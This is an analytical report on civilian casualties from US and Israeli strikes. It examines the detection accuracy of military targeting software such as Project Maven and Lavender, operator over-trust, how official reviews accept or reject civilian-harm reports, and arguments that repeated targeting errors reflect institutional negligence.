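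In a formerly classified file that NPR obtained, the military gave a further reason for rejecting Barakat's claim, writing that secondary explosions indicated weapons and explosives in the van. Common Dreams calls this untrue and compares it with the supposed second explosion in Kabul. The military's account is also hard to reconcile with the spokesman's statement that there was no evidence of weapons. The Pentagon never released the results of its second review, so the public can't tell whether the reviewers resolved the contradiction or considered Maven.

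Maven's speed might have protected civilians in other circumstances. On one occasion, US forces were about to fire when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view, in time for the strike to be stopped. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the Maven team later ran the software on the same video, it found the man in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. Faster detection helps only if the people watching then judge correctly who they are seeing.

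Such a replay is also one of the few ways to test what would have happened with or without the software. A member of the Maven team claimed that the ten people in Kabul would have lived if Google's resistance hadn't delayed the project. The military could run its models on the stored Kabul footage to see whether they detect the children. That would test only part of the claim, because the crew had also mistaken an aid worker's errands for an attack plan, and labels such as "car" or "person" wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

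### Four sources of error

When software contributes to a wrongful strike, the fault may lie in stale data, a wrong detection, misplaced trust by the user, or too little time to check. People can also misjudge a correct detection even when they have enough time, as they may have done at Barisha. The distinction matters because a better vision model would fix only the wrong detections.

Software can work correctly and still produce a misleading result if its data is out of date. A model may correctly outline a building, and the platform may correctly match it to a database entry that was true ten years ago. Investigators reportedly attributed the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, though Maven's part in it was unconfirmed, according to a broadcast transcript saved by Stealth Edit Watch. To find this kind of error, an investigator needs to know the date of the entry and who last checked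 it, because the model's accuracy would not reveal it.

### Maven's detection accuracy

Wrong detections were common at first. Manson told NPR that developers had repurposed models that originally recognised wedding cakes and bridal veils. On the battlefield, the models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. They also examined each frame of video separately, so labels flickered when a model recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. The special operators in Somalia found this so distracting that they disconnected the software.

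Several published figures give Maven's accuracy. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites Defense One for the most favourable early figure, and Kyiv Independent repeats Bloomberg's figures on recognising tanks.

| Conditions | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One week into combat trials | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
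| Early operations in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Models that worked in Afghanistan, moved to the Philippines | Success rate fell from 70% to 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Tanks, in several types of imagery | Maven about 60%, soldiers 84% | Kyiv Independent |
| Tanks in snow | Maven 30% | Kyiv Independent |
| Ukraine, long after Maven's introduction there | Ten false detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

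The first two rows look contradictory, but they may measure different things. Imagine a stretch of video with 100 real people and vehicles. The model labels 80 of them, and also puts labels on 100 trees and rocks. It has found 80 percent of what was there. But only 80 of its 180 labels are correct:

80 / 180 ≈ 44 percent

So 56 percent of the detections are wrong. A developer could honestly report the 80 percent figure, and an operator the 56 percent figure. The operator's figure is usually more important for civilians, because an analyst who sees a label wants to know how likely it is to be true. The 80 percent figure may also have come from easier footage or been too optimistic.

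The accuracy figures depend heavily on the landscape. The models had been trained on people against the dusty yellow ground of Afghanistan, but in the Philippines people walked in front of green jungle. In Ukraine the models did poorly with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Airwars writes that accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq, where al-Rawi died, while the Kyiv Independent gives 30 percent for snow. Both numbers seem to come from Bloomberg, and The Independent refers only to "some conditions". It would therefore be wrong to assume that Maven was under 30 percent accurate in al-Qaim.

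Applying the early figures to today's models would be equally wrong. During the war in Ukraine, technicians gathered new satellite images and retrained algorithms overnight. The team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* now lists models that "meet or exceed" human performance among Maven's achievements. That is plausible given how much computer vision has improved since 2017, but comparing it with the older results would require knowing the terrain, objects and image quality in the agency's tests.

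### Trust and time to check

A false detection does no harm if somebody catches it, or if nobody is using the software, as in Somalia after the operators disconnected it. By the time US staff were using the software to support Ukraine, many relied on it heavily. One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

This sounds like automation bias, but the quotation alone doesn't prove it. If the detections were obvious tanks in an open field, accepting them quickly was reasonable. The military could test for this by inserting known false detections into the feed during an exercise and counting how many its officers accept. Airport security does something similar when it inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

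Moore told Bloomberg that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off", which is true when a cloud is labelled as a school bus. A mistake is much less obvious when a civilian truck is labelled as a truck in a place where the analyst expects rocket launchers, and that sort of mistake is more likely to get someone killed.

Even a sceptical officer needs time to check targets. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 had the same worry, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

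Whether reviewers had enough time depends on how many there were as well as on the daily total. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets would take 833 hours, or about 70 people working 12-hour shifts. A 20-person cell, like the one in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, would have less than three minutes per target. The US military has not published how many reviewers it used in the Iran war or how long they spent, so the claim that they had too little time is plausible but untested.

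False detections also take up analysts' time. At ten per square kilometre, a search of 100 square kilometres produces 1,000 of them. If an analyst needs ten seconds to dismiss each one, they would spend nearly three hours doing so before any work on the real targets.

### Lavender's reported error rate

Lavender is Israeli software that rates people in Gaza as likely members of armed groups. There is testimony about how much its users trusted it and how much time they spent reviewing its output. The users also reportedly knew its error rate when they acted, and no public source provides such a figure for Maven's strikes.

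The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in April 2024, in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, that intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. They found about 90 percent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the list. At one stage the list had 37,000 names. If the sample was representative, the number of people wrongly flagged was about:

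37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

The estimate of 3,700 is rough. With a sample of 400, for instance, sampling error alone would make anything from about 2,600 to 4,800 plausible. The error rate would also change if the army lowered the score needed to get on the list. The estimate covers people flagged in error, and nobody has established how many of them were killed.

One of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human". At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours. Fifty people working 12-hour shifts could have spent half an hour on each name and finished in about a month. Reviewers can check whether a man belongs to Hamas well before anyone is ready to strike him, so the shortage of time seems to have been at least partly a choice.

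If this account is right, the error with Lavender was more that officers trusted its output too much than that it misidentified people. Every classifier makes mistakes, and an officer who approved names without a real check could expect about one in ten to be wrong. Maven's early users in Somalia had a worse tool, so they switched it off.

The Israeli military denied the account, saying it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial mostly concerns the software's purpose and the official rules, while Abraham's sources described what officers did with it during the first weeks of the war. A database can also produce scores that hurried officers treat as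 decisions. His six sources were anonymous, but all were intelligence officers with first-hand experience, and their accounts are specific enough to take seriously. A log showing how long each officer spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would settle much of the dispute.

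## How official reviews reject or miss reports of civilian harm

Armed forces' own reviews can be wrong for years, even though they draw on logs, footage and intelligence that reporters lack. On 1 April 2018 a US aircraft struck a vehicle near El Buur in central Somalia, and Africa Command announced that the strike had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, according to The Intercept. In 2025, after civil society groups sent in more information, it accepted that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. Its reviewers had re-examined the original footage with new methods and interviewed more people.

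Official reviews can reject or miss a true report at several points before the command issues its finding, and few reports get as many chances to be accepted as this one did.

### From a report to a finding

Suppose again that a relative writes to the command about three workers killed in the warehouse. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, sent to Congress in August 2026, sets out the minimum information the assessment cell needs: the date, time and specific location, and some indication that the incident caused harm and that US forces were responsible. If something is missing, the cell should ask the sender where practicable. U.S. Africa Command's *Civilian Harm Report*, its web page for complaints, asks for an e-mail address or phone number for this purpose. If nobody can reach the sender, the cell cannot ask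 them to clarify a vague location.

According to the same page, the command received no new reports in the quarter ending in June 2025, during a record year for strikes in Somalia. The strikes may have harmed few people, or most of the people they harmed may not have known where to send a report.

When the cell compares the message with the log of US operations, it is supposed to search a wide enough area and period, but a real strike can still fail to match because of differences in time zone or spelling. Military logs often use Greenwich time. If a bomb falls in Mosul at 1:30 am on 12 May, a log in Greenwich time records it at 22:30 on 11 May. Place names can also be spelled differently, and the Pentagon's own report has "El Burr" for El Buur.

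Outside investigators also find it hard to match acknowledged strikes to the incidents they have recorded. When the United States accepted that a strike in February 2019 had harmed civilians at Baghuz, in eastern Syria, Airwars (2022) found at least three incidents in its archive that might be that strike.

Sometimes it is unclear which force should record an attack. In early 2018, US troops were working with Kenyan forces near Sungunni, Somalia, when a 20-year-old woman was shot in the arm during a firefight. The Americans treated her and reported the injury, but said that they had never fired and that nobody could know who shot her. The Intercept obtained an internal Africa Command file that marks this report "credible". The command never disclosed the report, and its spokesman later said that only the El Buur report had been credible. The command can therefore judge a report credible internally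 and still leave it out of the public total.

If the cell finds a matching operation, the assessors apply the "more likely than not" test. They should accept the report if they have reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians and no stronger reason to believe the opposite. They should therefore accept a believable witness's account when the military has no evidence either way. But reviewers may treat a video with no visible civilians as the stronger reason. Such a video can miss civilians because a roof hides the people under it, and a drone that arrives ten minutes before the strike hasn't filmed who went in an hour earlier.

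The rule that assessors must not have taken part in the strike may also be less strict than it sounds. In its account of three strikes in Yemen, the Pentagon says that "the involved unit" conducted no interviews or site visits. If this means the unit that carried out the strikes, that unit was also responsible for gathering the evidence about them. But the phrase may only be a clumsy reference to the assessors.

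Modest losses at each step add up. As an invented example, take 100 true reports. Suppose 80 percent of them have a usable date and place, 80 percent of those match a log entry, and the reviewers see signs of civilians in 60 percent of the matched cases:

100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 38

The command would accept 38 true reports and reject or drop 62, without anyone acting in bad faith.

### Site visits and interviews

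Evidence from the ground could save many of these reports from rejection, but American reviewers seldom collect it. *In Search of Answers*, a 2020 study by researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School, analysed 228 US military investigations of alleged civilian casualties. Investigators inspected the site in only 16 percent of the cases, according to The Intercept (2020). According to The Nation's (2024) summary of the study, they interviewed military witnesses but almost totally ignored survivors and relatives, and most incidents were never investigated.

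Someone had thought all 228 cases worth investigating, so site visits were probably even rarer in routine assessments. Priyanka Motaparthy, who co-wrote the study, argues that investigators who never see the weapon fragments and the damage may not understand what the attack hit. That is plausible, but a low rate of site visits doesn't prove that the findings were wrong, and testing them requires visiting the places that the reviewers didn't.

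The journalist Azmat Khan investigated the US military's reviews of civilian harm for the New York Times, which obtained confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018. The assessments filled more than 5,400 pages, according to Common Dreams' *Documents show U.S. killed thousands of civilians in recent air wars* (2021). Khan's *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021) describes how the reporters looked for patterns across the assessments, which military officials admitted they had not done. The reporters also visited more than 100 sites where people had died and interviewed scores of survivors and officials.

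Some of the files show the military correcting itself. In November 2015, US forces in Ramadi watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they took for an Islamic State position, and they struck the building. Reviewers later realised that the object was a child, who died in the strike. In another case, US forces attacked a car they had mistaken for a bomb. They killed Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, his wife and their two children, who were in the car fleeing the fighting, and three other civilians. Neither case led to a finding of wrongdoing, according to The New York Times.

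The reporters also found hundreds of deaths on their visits that weren't in the files, according to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*. This is strong evidence that the reviews missed deaths, but it can't establish how often, because the reporters went to places where they already knew or suspected that civilians had died.

An earlier survey by Khan is better for estimating how often airstrikes killed civilians. Starting in 2016, she and a sociologist investigated 103 strikes in a sample area of northern Iraq and interviewed officers and witnesses. They found that one strike in five had killed a civilian. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that this was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, which implies an official rate of about one strike in 155.

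With 103 strikes, chance alone could easily have moved the result by about eight percentage points either way. Even at 12 percent, the rate would be nearly 19 times the official one. If the sample area was more crowded than most places the coalition bombed, that may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Reviewers can also disregard good evidence that others have collected on the ground. On 2 August 2018, a US strike north-west of Mogadishu killed four men in a vehicle, and Africa Command called them all terrorists. Amnesty International interviewed seven people, including witnesses, and concluded that three of the dead were a businessman and two well-diggers. In its reply, the command discussed only a report on a Somali news site that it considered sympathetic to al-Shabaab. It was reasonable to distrust the site, but that was no reason to ignore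 Amnesty's interviews.

The command made a weaker case in its internal file on this strike than in its public statement. Reviewers judged only two of the four men to be armed and linked three of the four to al-Shabaab through unspecified "circumstantial factors". They still marked the report of civilian harm "not credible". The file lists 14 allegations for 2018, only two of them as credible, and contains no sign that anyone interviewed witnesses or relatives.

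### Reviewing a strike through the camera that guided it

Officers decide to fire based on drone footage, and reviewers then use the same footage to judge whether firing was reasonable. In the law journal article *Above the law*, Krebs (2023) examines this problem in four cases, including the 2021 Kabul strike, for which American or Israeli forces released material from their investigations.

In another, on 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators saw children run into a Hamas compound at Gaza's harbour and mistook them for fighters. The first missile killed one of them. The others ran, and a second missile hit them on the public beach outside. The attack killed four boys of the Bakr family, aged 10 and 11, and injured four other children.

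Journalists in a nearby hotel had photographed the group from the ground, and their pictures obviously show children. Israel's Attorney General accepted this but judged the attack from the position of the person who approved it, who had only the view from above. A military expert who reviewed the footage for the state found it "very difficult" to tell that the figures weren't adults.

Krebs points out that this reasoning excuses the officers by showing that their camera was unfit for confirming that no civilians were present, which is how they had used it. If it couldn't distinguish a 10-year-old from a man, the reviewers should have explained why the force relied on it, and they didn't. After the first missile, the operators had also asked over the radio where the compound ended, and apparently nobody answered before the second. A review that only clears the officers won't prevent similar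 attacks, even though it would be unfair to convict an officer for failing to see what the screen didn't show.

An earlier Israeli inquiry stopped at a similar point. In January 2009, soldiers ordered about 100 members of the Al-Samouni family in Gaza into one house. The next morning five men stepped out to collect firewood, and officers looking at a grainy drone image mistook the wood for rocket-propelled grenades. The shelling that followed killed 21 people. The inquiry blamed the misreading of the image but didn't examine why it happened, even though the ground battalion had information about the order for the family to gather there.

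American investigators went further after a gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 patients and staff. They listed twelve technical failures and several communication breakdowns, and the military disciplined 16 people. The crew's infrared sensors couldn't show the coloured markings that identified the building as a hospital. Reviewers can therefore examine the limits of the equipment as well as the decisions of its users.

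Krebs also cites an experiment in which McGuirl, Sarter and Woods simulated decisions under pressure. Nearly all the participants missed important changes that the aerial images didn't show but other sources did. Reviewers have more time than the participants had, so the images may distract them less.

Krebs calls the evidence anecdotal, and four cases are too few to establish how common the problem is. In all four, the military had already admitted killing civilians and released some of its findings. The study therefore excludes the reports where reliance on footage would matter most, those that reviewers rejected because they saw nobody on the video.

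### Official and independent totals

The gap between official and independent counts varies enormously from one campaign to another.

| Campaign | Civilian deaths the US accepts | Airwars's minimum | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deir Ezzor, Syria | Fewer than 30 | 695 | About 3% |
| Mosul, Iraq | Not given separately | Not given separately | More than a third |
| War against Islamic State as a whole, as of August 2022 | 1,417 | 8,192 | 17% |
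| Somalia since 2007 | 6 | 91 | 7% |
| Yemen, 2025 | 153 | 224 | 68% |

The official count of civilian deaths in Somalia rose from five to six when Africa Command accepted the boy's death at El Buur. That count is less than 4 percent of Airwars's highest estimate, 167 deaths.

Airwars can also be wrong about who attacked or who was a civilian, so these percentages aren't error rates. Identifying the attacker is hard in Deir Ezzor because Syrian and Russian aircraft were bombing the same province. But for the official figure to be right, more than nine-tenths of Airwars's minimum count would have to be wrong. The United States has accepted over a third of the count that Airwars's methods produced for Mosul.

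Better evidence from Mosul probably explains part of the difference. Reporters and investigators could reach the city fairly soon after the fighting, while eastern Syria was much harder to reach. The United States acknowledged 105 civilian deaths from one strike in Mosul in March 2017.

The "more likely than not" test can also lower the total even when reviewers judge every case correctly. If ten reports each describe one death and each has a 40 percent chance of being true, reviewers should reject all ten, and the official count would be zero. On average, though, four of those deaths would have occurred. A total that counts only accepted cases will be too low when many reports are weak but not baseless. Publishing a separate figure for unresolved reports would avoid this without requiring the military to accept claims it doubts.

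Other gaps come from how reviewers classify the dead. On 18 March 2019, near the end of the battle for Baghuz, US aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd and then 2,000-pound bombs on the survivors. The military first assessed that about 70 people had died, most of them women and children, according to Ramming Chappell (2024). An Air Force lawyer flagged a possible war crime, but no investigation followed. The coalition twice rejected the report of civilian deaths as "non-credible" and reopened it only after the New York Times exposed the strike.

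In 2022 a review of the Baghuz strike under General Michael Garrett concluded that nearly all the dead were fighters, while local sources alleged at least 160 civilian deaths. The Pentagon published only a summary. Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* recounts that officials told the New York Times the review had classed every adult man at the site as a fighter, armed or not. If so, the review would have produced a low civilian count regardless of how many of the men had been fighting.

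Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until 2017, described a similar rule for Somalia. He said forces could treat men of military age as legitimate targets if they saw the men with suspected al-Shabaab members in areas that supported the group. Africa Command disputed his account but wouldn't explain its own standard.

### The Pentagon's report on 2025

In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that US forces had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025. *US military operations killed 153 civilians* (Singh and Ali, 2026) compares this with two deaths accepted for 2024. All 153 died in three airstrikes on Yemen in April 2025, during the campaign against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group that controls much of the country. Most died in two of the strikes, which hit the port of Ras Isa and a migrant detention centre in Saada.

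| Strike | Pentagon: killed | Pentagon: injured | Airwars: killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 | 3–4 at first |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 | At least 84 |
| Saada detention centre, 28 April | 68 | 47 | 68 |

The reviewers visited none of the three sites and interviewed no witnesses because they considered the areas too contested. They relied on US intelligence, imagery and public sources. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the group had referred all three cases to the military. For Saada, Amnesty International's *Yemen* had also presented survivors' testimony and an analysis of satellite images. Reviewers who can't reach a site can therefore still accept a report of civilian harm, if outsiders have already collected good evidence and the reviewers are willing to use it.

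The Department of War carelessly left a contradiction in the final version of the document. The table gives 68 killed and 47 injured at Saada, but the text below it reverses the two numbers. The table must be right, because only its figures add up to the official totals. Airwars found that the centre had held 115 people, the sum of the two numbers.

The reviewers were much better at recognizing civilian harm from large attacks than from small ones. Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents in Yemen. By that count, the Pentagon had accepted about a tenth of the incidents but two-thirds of the deaths. The other deaths occurred in smaller strikes, which killed between two and three civilians on average. Such strikes leave fewer witnesses and attract fewer reporters. Other counts of the campaign are close to Airwars's. The Costs of War Project at Brown University found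 208 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the Yemen Data Project found at least 238.

Some of the missing deaths may still be added to the official total. Fifteen incidents in Yemen and three in Somalia were still open, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). But the 15 open cases and three accepted ones leave at least a dozen of Airwars's Yemen incidents unaccounted for, unless the Pentagon divides the incidents differently.

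The Pentagon doesn't give locations for the open Somali cases, so it isn't clear whether they include the November 2025 attack on Jamaame. The Guardian (2026) found that the attack killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. Seven months later, the United States had not admitted any of these deaths, and no official had contacted the bereaved families.

*2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) also reports nine deaths from earlier years that the Pentagon newly accepted. One is the boy at El Buur. The other eight died in a ground operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018, and the assessment of that case included interviews and site visits. Old cases can therefore succeed, but these families waited about eight years.

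*Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that US forces killed more than 120 people in 2025 in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Pentagon accepted no civilian deaths from these strikes. The main dispute is whether the dead were civilians. The administration calls them "narcoterrorists", and the Pentagon's count of civilian casualties leaves out anyone it considers to have lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities, so it would record no civilian deaths if it put everyone aboard in that category.

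The Pentagon published no evidence about the people on the boats, so the zero is only a restatement of the administration's legal position. Turse reports that a senior officer had told Congress in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking.

Even for the civilian deaths it acknowledged in Yemen, the Pentagon gave the date, place and type of each operation but did not say what the attackers thought they were hitting or what had gone wrong. It also decided against paying the families in all three cases and gave no reason.

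### When a military is right to reject a report

The Pentagon argues that its totals differ from those of outside groups partly because it has planning data and intelligence that they don't. This is true, and that information sometimes settles a case. If a complete log shows that no US or allied aircraft was within range, the command should reject a claim of an American strike, though the deaths may be real and another force responsible. Evidence that only the military holds can also raise a count, and may have done so in Sanaa. In Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's case, the military was more certain than Airwars that the dead man was a civilian.

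Classified evidence is a weaker reason for rejecting a report of civilian harm when it doesn't cover the disputed point. Footage of a roof can't show that a house was empty, and an intercept about one passenger doesn't show that the other three were fighters. Reviewers could usually describe the kind of evidence they relied on without revealing how they got it. When they give only their conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether it rests on a decisive log entry or a blurred video.

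Some reports are also false, and armed groups have reasons to invent or exaggerate civilian deaths. The assessment cells must therefore consider how reliable a source is and watch for disinformation. They can justifiably leave a death out of the total if the only evidence is an anonymous claim on a partisan website, with no names, pictures or second source. But a weak claim doesn't justify dismissing a separate claim from named witnesses, as Africa Command did with Amnesty's evidence from August 2018. Reviewers also can't conclude from one exaggerated number that nobody died.

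Enemies can conceal deaths too. Fighters without uniforms look like civilians, and their comrades may take away the weapons or bury the bodies before anyone can examine them. A group that controls the area can also keep investigators out. These obstacles are a good reason to record a victim's status as unknown or postpone a finding, but a poor reason to call the victim a fighter, because the law of war requires a presumption of civilian status when there is doubt.

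Sometimes a military admits a death but blames the enemy for it. In an internal file, Africa Command accepted that a raid near an Islamic school in January 2018 caused civilian casualties, and attributed them to al-Shabaab's use of human shields. According to a local report, five children and a teacher died. Using human shields is a crime and may affect whether the attack was lawful, but the dead are still civilians. Africa Command never publicly acknowledged the casualties.

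### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

Israel set up a permanent fact-finding mechanism under its General Staff during the 2014 Gaza war. Officers from outside the chain of command under review collect footage, records and testimony. They pass their findings to the Military Advocate General, the armed forces' chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. This separates the decision from the responsible commander more clearly than the American procedure does. The process is still not independent, because the Military Advocate General's office also advises the armed forces on their operations.

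Unlike the American instruction, Israel's system also lets families challenge the result. The Bakr family appealed to the Attorney General, who rejected the appeal in 2019, and then petitioned the High Court. The court denied the petition in April 2022, nearly eight years after the boys' deaths. It had examined confidential intelligence that the family couldn't see, so they lacked the evidence they needed to argue their case effectively.

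The mechanism worked much faster after the night of 1 April 2024, when an Israeli drone hit three cars of the aid group World Central Kitchen one after another and killed seven workers. The group had coordinated its route with the military in advance. Four days later the military published a summary of the inquiry. Officers had seen a gunman on an aid truck and wrongly concluded that Hamas fighters were travelling in the cars. The people directing the drone hadn't received details of the route, and its camera couldn't show the logos on the car roofs in the dark. The military called the attack a serious violation of its procedures, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders.

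The Israeli military's review of its strike on a World Central Kitchen convoy was more candid than most of the American reviews, and it came before the evidence could disappear. The case was also unusually easy to prove because the charity had a record of its coordination with the military, the marked cars were still on the road, and six of the dead were foreigners whose governments demanded answers. World Central Kitchen still called for an independent investigation, arguing that the military couldn't credibly investigate its own failure.

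The inquiry had a short deadline and a narrow subject, so it explained how officers had misread one convoy but not how often they had made the same mistake with Palestinian cars whose routes nobody had registered.

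## The argument that repeated mistakes amount to negligence

Like the Israeli inquiry, the US Air Force's review of the Kabul drone strike explained one attack, but its published findings did not address how often similar errors had occurred. After the Pentagon admitted that its drone had killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new investigation by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general. Said interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike, and reconstructed the day without relying on earlier reviews, according to the Department of Defense's one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). His full report is classified, as is a separate study by the DoD Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022).

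Said concluded that the people involved had sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat. He blamed the deaths on execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. The strike team was looking for a white Toyota Corolla, and the attacker at the airport three days earlier had carried explosives in a computer bag. Zemari Ahmadi was driving a white Corolla, and when he picked up a computer bag, the team took this as further evidence. According to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), Said told reporters that US forces never found the Corolla the intelligence referred to.

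In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said says of the team's conclusion about the car, "It was not unreasonable; it just turned out to be incorrect." He called the strike unique. Analysts usually watch a suspect for days before a counterterrorism strike, but this team had eight hours, expected another bombing and had no troops outside the airport. He recommended guarding against confirmation bias, sharing information better and reviewing how crews look for civilians before firing. He also wanted a red team to challenge the intelligence, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Austin asked two senior commanders whether anyone should face discipline. They recommended none, and he agreed, as OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reports.

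Said told reporters that no one's conduct amounted to criminal negligence, and also that the strike wasn't negligence at all. The second claim is much broader, because people can be negligent without committing a crime. Steven Kwon, the head of the aid group that employed Ahmadi, asked how there could be a mistake when "no one acted wrongly", according to Common Dreams' *Denial of Wrongdoing in Deadly Kabul Strike Reveals 'Systemic Problem' at Pentagon*.

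### Lewis's reply

Larry Lewis answered within days, in his article on hidden negligence for Just Security. He thought the fault lay with the Department of Defense as a whole. His argument has five steps:

1. Errors like those in Kabul recurred across about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm that he had analysed since 2007.
2. The department knew what caused them, or could easily have found out.
3. Workable remedies existed.
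4. The department didn't adopt them, or let them lapse.
5. Failing to adopt workable remedies for a known and deadly error is negligence, even if each operator acted reasonably.

Lewis supports this with four signs of negligence: unused solutions, unlearned lessons, absent leadership and missing resources.

Lewis gives two examples of unused solutions. One is zooming out before firing, which US forces had adopted in Afghanistan. He believed that Ahmadi's family had been outside the camera's frame and that the old problem had therefore returned. The other is checking data on aid offices. Ahmadi had spent much of the day at the office of an organisation funded by the US government, and its location should have been in the data behind the no-strike list. Lewis thinks targeting teams tend to search for information about threats and neglect information about civilians.

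As evidence of unlearned lessons, Lewis cites his own 2013 report for the Joint Staff, which warned that US forces often mistook civilians for fighters. In Afghanistan, misidentification had caused half of all civilian harm incidents. A 2018 Joint Staff review nevertheless relied largely on interviews with military personnel and asserted that there was no such problem. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, another specialist in civilian harm, added a dissenting footnote. Presidential policies in 2013 and 2016 had required the government to learn from such incidents, but Lewis says nobody acted on either. He and Holewinski offered to help with the Kabul investigation and got no answer.

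Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set up a working group on civilian casualties in 2009 and led it himself for two years. The military disbanded it after casualties in Afghanistan fell. Congress later required the Pentagon to name a senior official for the issue, and it gave the job to a deputy under secretary who already had many other duties. Lewis noticed that this official made no public statement about the Kabul strike.

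The department also spent almost nothing on the problem. Lewis counted fewer than a handful of people working on it. The Joint Staff gave the 2018 review to the National Defense University, which had no expertise in civilian harm but cost nothing to use, and two research organisations had to donate their specialists. Lewis suggested that Congress set aside at least $10 million a year, or about one dollar in every 70,000 of a budget of more than $700 billion.

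### A thousand careful operators

Imagine a thousand drone operators, each of whom carries out one strike a year. All of them are careful, and each strike has a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong person. Someone in the force has discovered a 30-second check that halves this risk, but nobody has made it standard. The expected number of wrongful strikes a year is:

without the check: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

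with the check: 1,000 × 0.005 = 5

The check would take the whole force a little over eight hours a year and prevent five wrongful strikes.

A reviewer who examines the ten wrongful strikes one at a time would find nobody at fault, because each operator followed the training and made an understandable error. Nor could the reviewer say that the missing check caused a particular death, since it had only an even chance of preventing that error. If the check prevented 40 percent of errors instead of half, the reviewer could correctly write in every file that the strike would probably have happened anyway, even though the check would have prevented four of the ten.

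The operators can't see the pattern either, because at one strike a year each makes an average of one error per century. Only someone with several years of records from the whole force could notice it. Ten errors one year and five the next could be luck, but 50 errors in five years without the check and 25 in five years with it would be hard to explain as luck.

The example supports Lewis's conclusion but not all of his argument for it. He claims that mistakes which seem reasonable in isolation add up to a lack of care when there are thousands of them, but the number alone doesn't establish a lack of care. If no check existed, the thousand operators would still hit ten wrong people a year and nobody would be negligent, though there might be good reasons to carry out fewer strikes. The institution is at fault because it had a cheap and effective check and didn't use it. A large number of incidents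 matters mainly as evidence that the error was regular enough for the institution to have studied it.

Human operators make many of their errors independently, but if all thousand use the same model or the same outdated database, one flaw can cause errors in many strikes. A central office can then prevent those errors with one correction, so it has less excuse for leaving the flaw in place. Devitt (2022), a researcher on military AI, argues that targeting software will amplify the values and procedures a military already has. She also worries that militaries will pressure conscientious operators to accept a machine's assessment and that the public will then blame the operators for the result.

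### How often the same errors happen

The public can't inspect Lewis's 2,000 incidents. His fullest published summary of them is in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote. According to the paper, commanders knowingly accepted civilian harm for a military gain in some incidents. In the vast majority, people either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters. The paper gives no number for either kind of error, so outsiders can't check how Lewis sorted the cases.

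It also isn't clear that all 2,000 incidents were American attacks. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study from CNA, the research organisation where Lewis worked, drew on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. His work on Yemen includes attacks on hospitals by the Saudi-led coalition. Lewis claims at least one American incident a week since September 2001, but 2,000 incidents over those 20 years would be nearly two a week, so some of them could have been attacks by other forces.

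Other evidence makes it believable that the mistakes recur. Azmat Khan and her colleagues at the New York Times found patterns of failure in a different set of records, the Pentagon's own assessments from Iraq and Syria. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that investigators had made recommendations like Said's many times after similar incidents.

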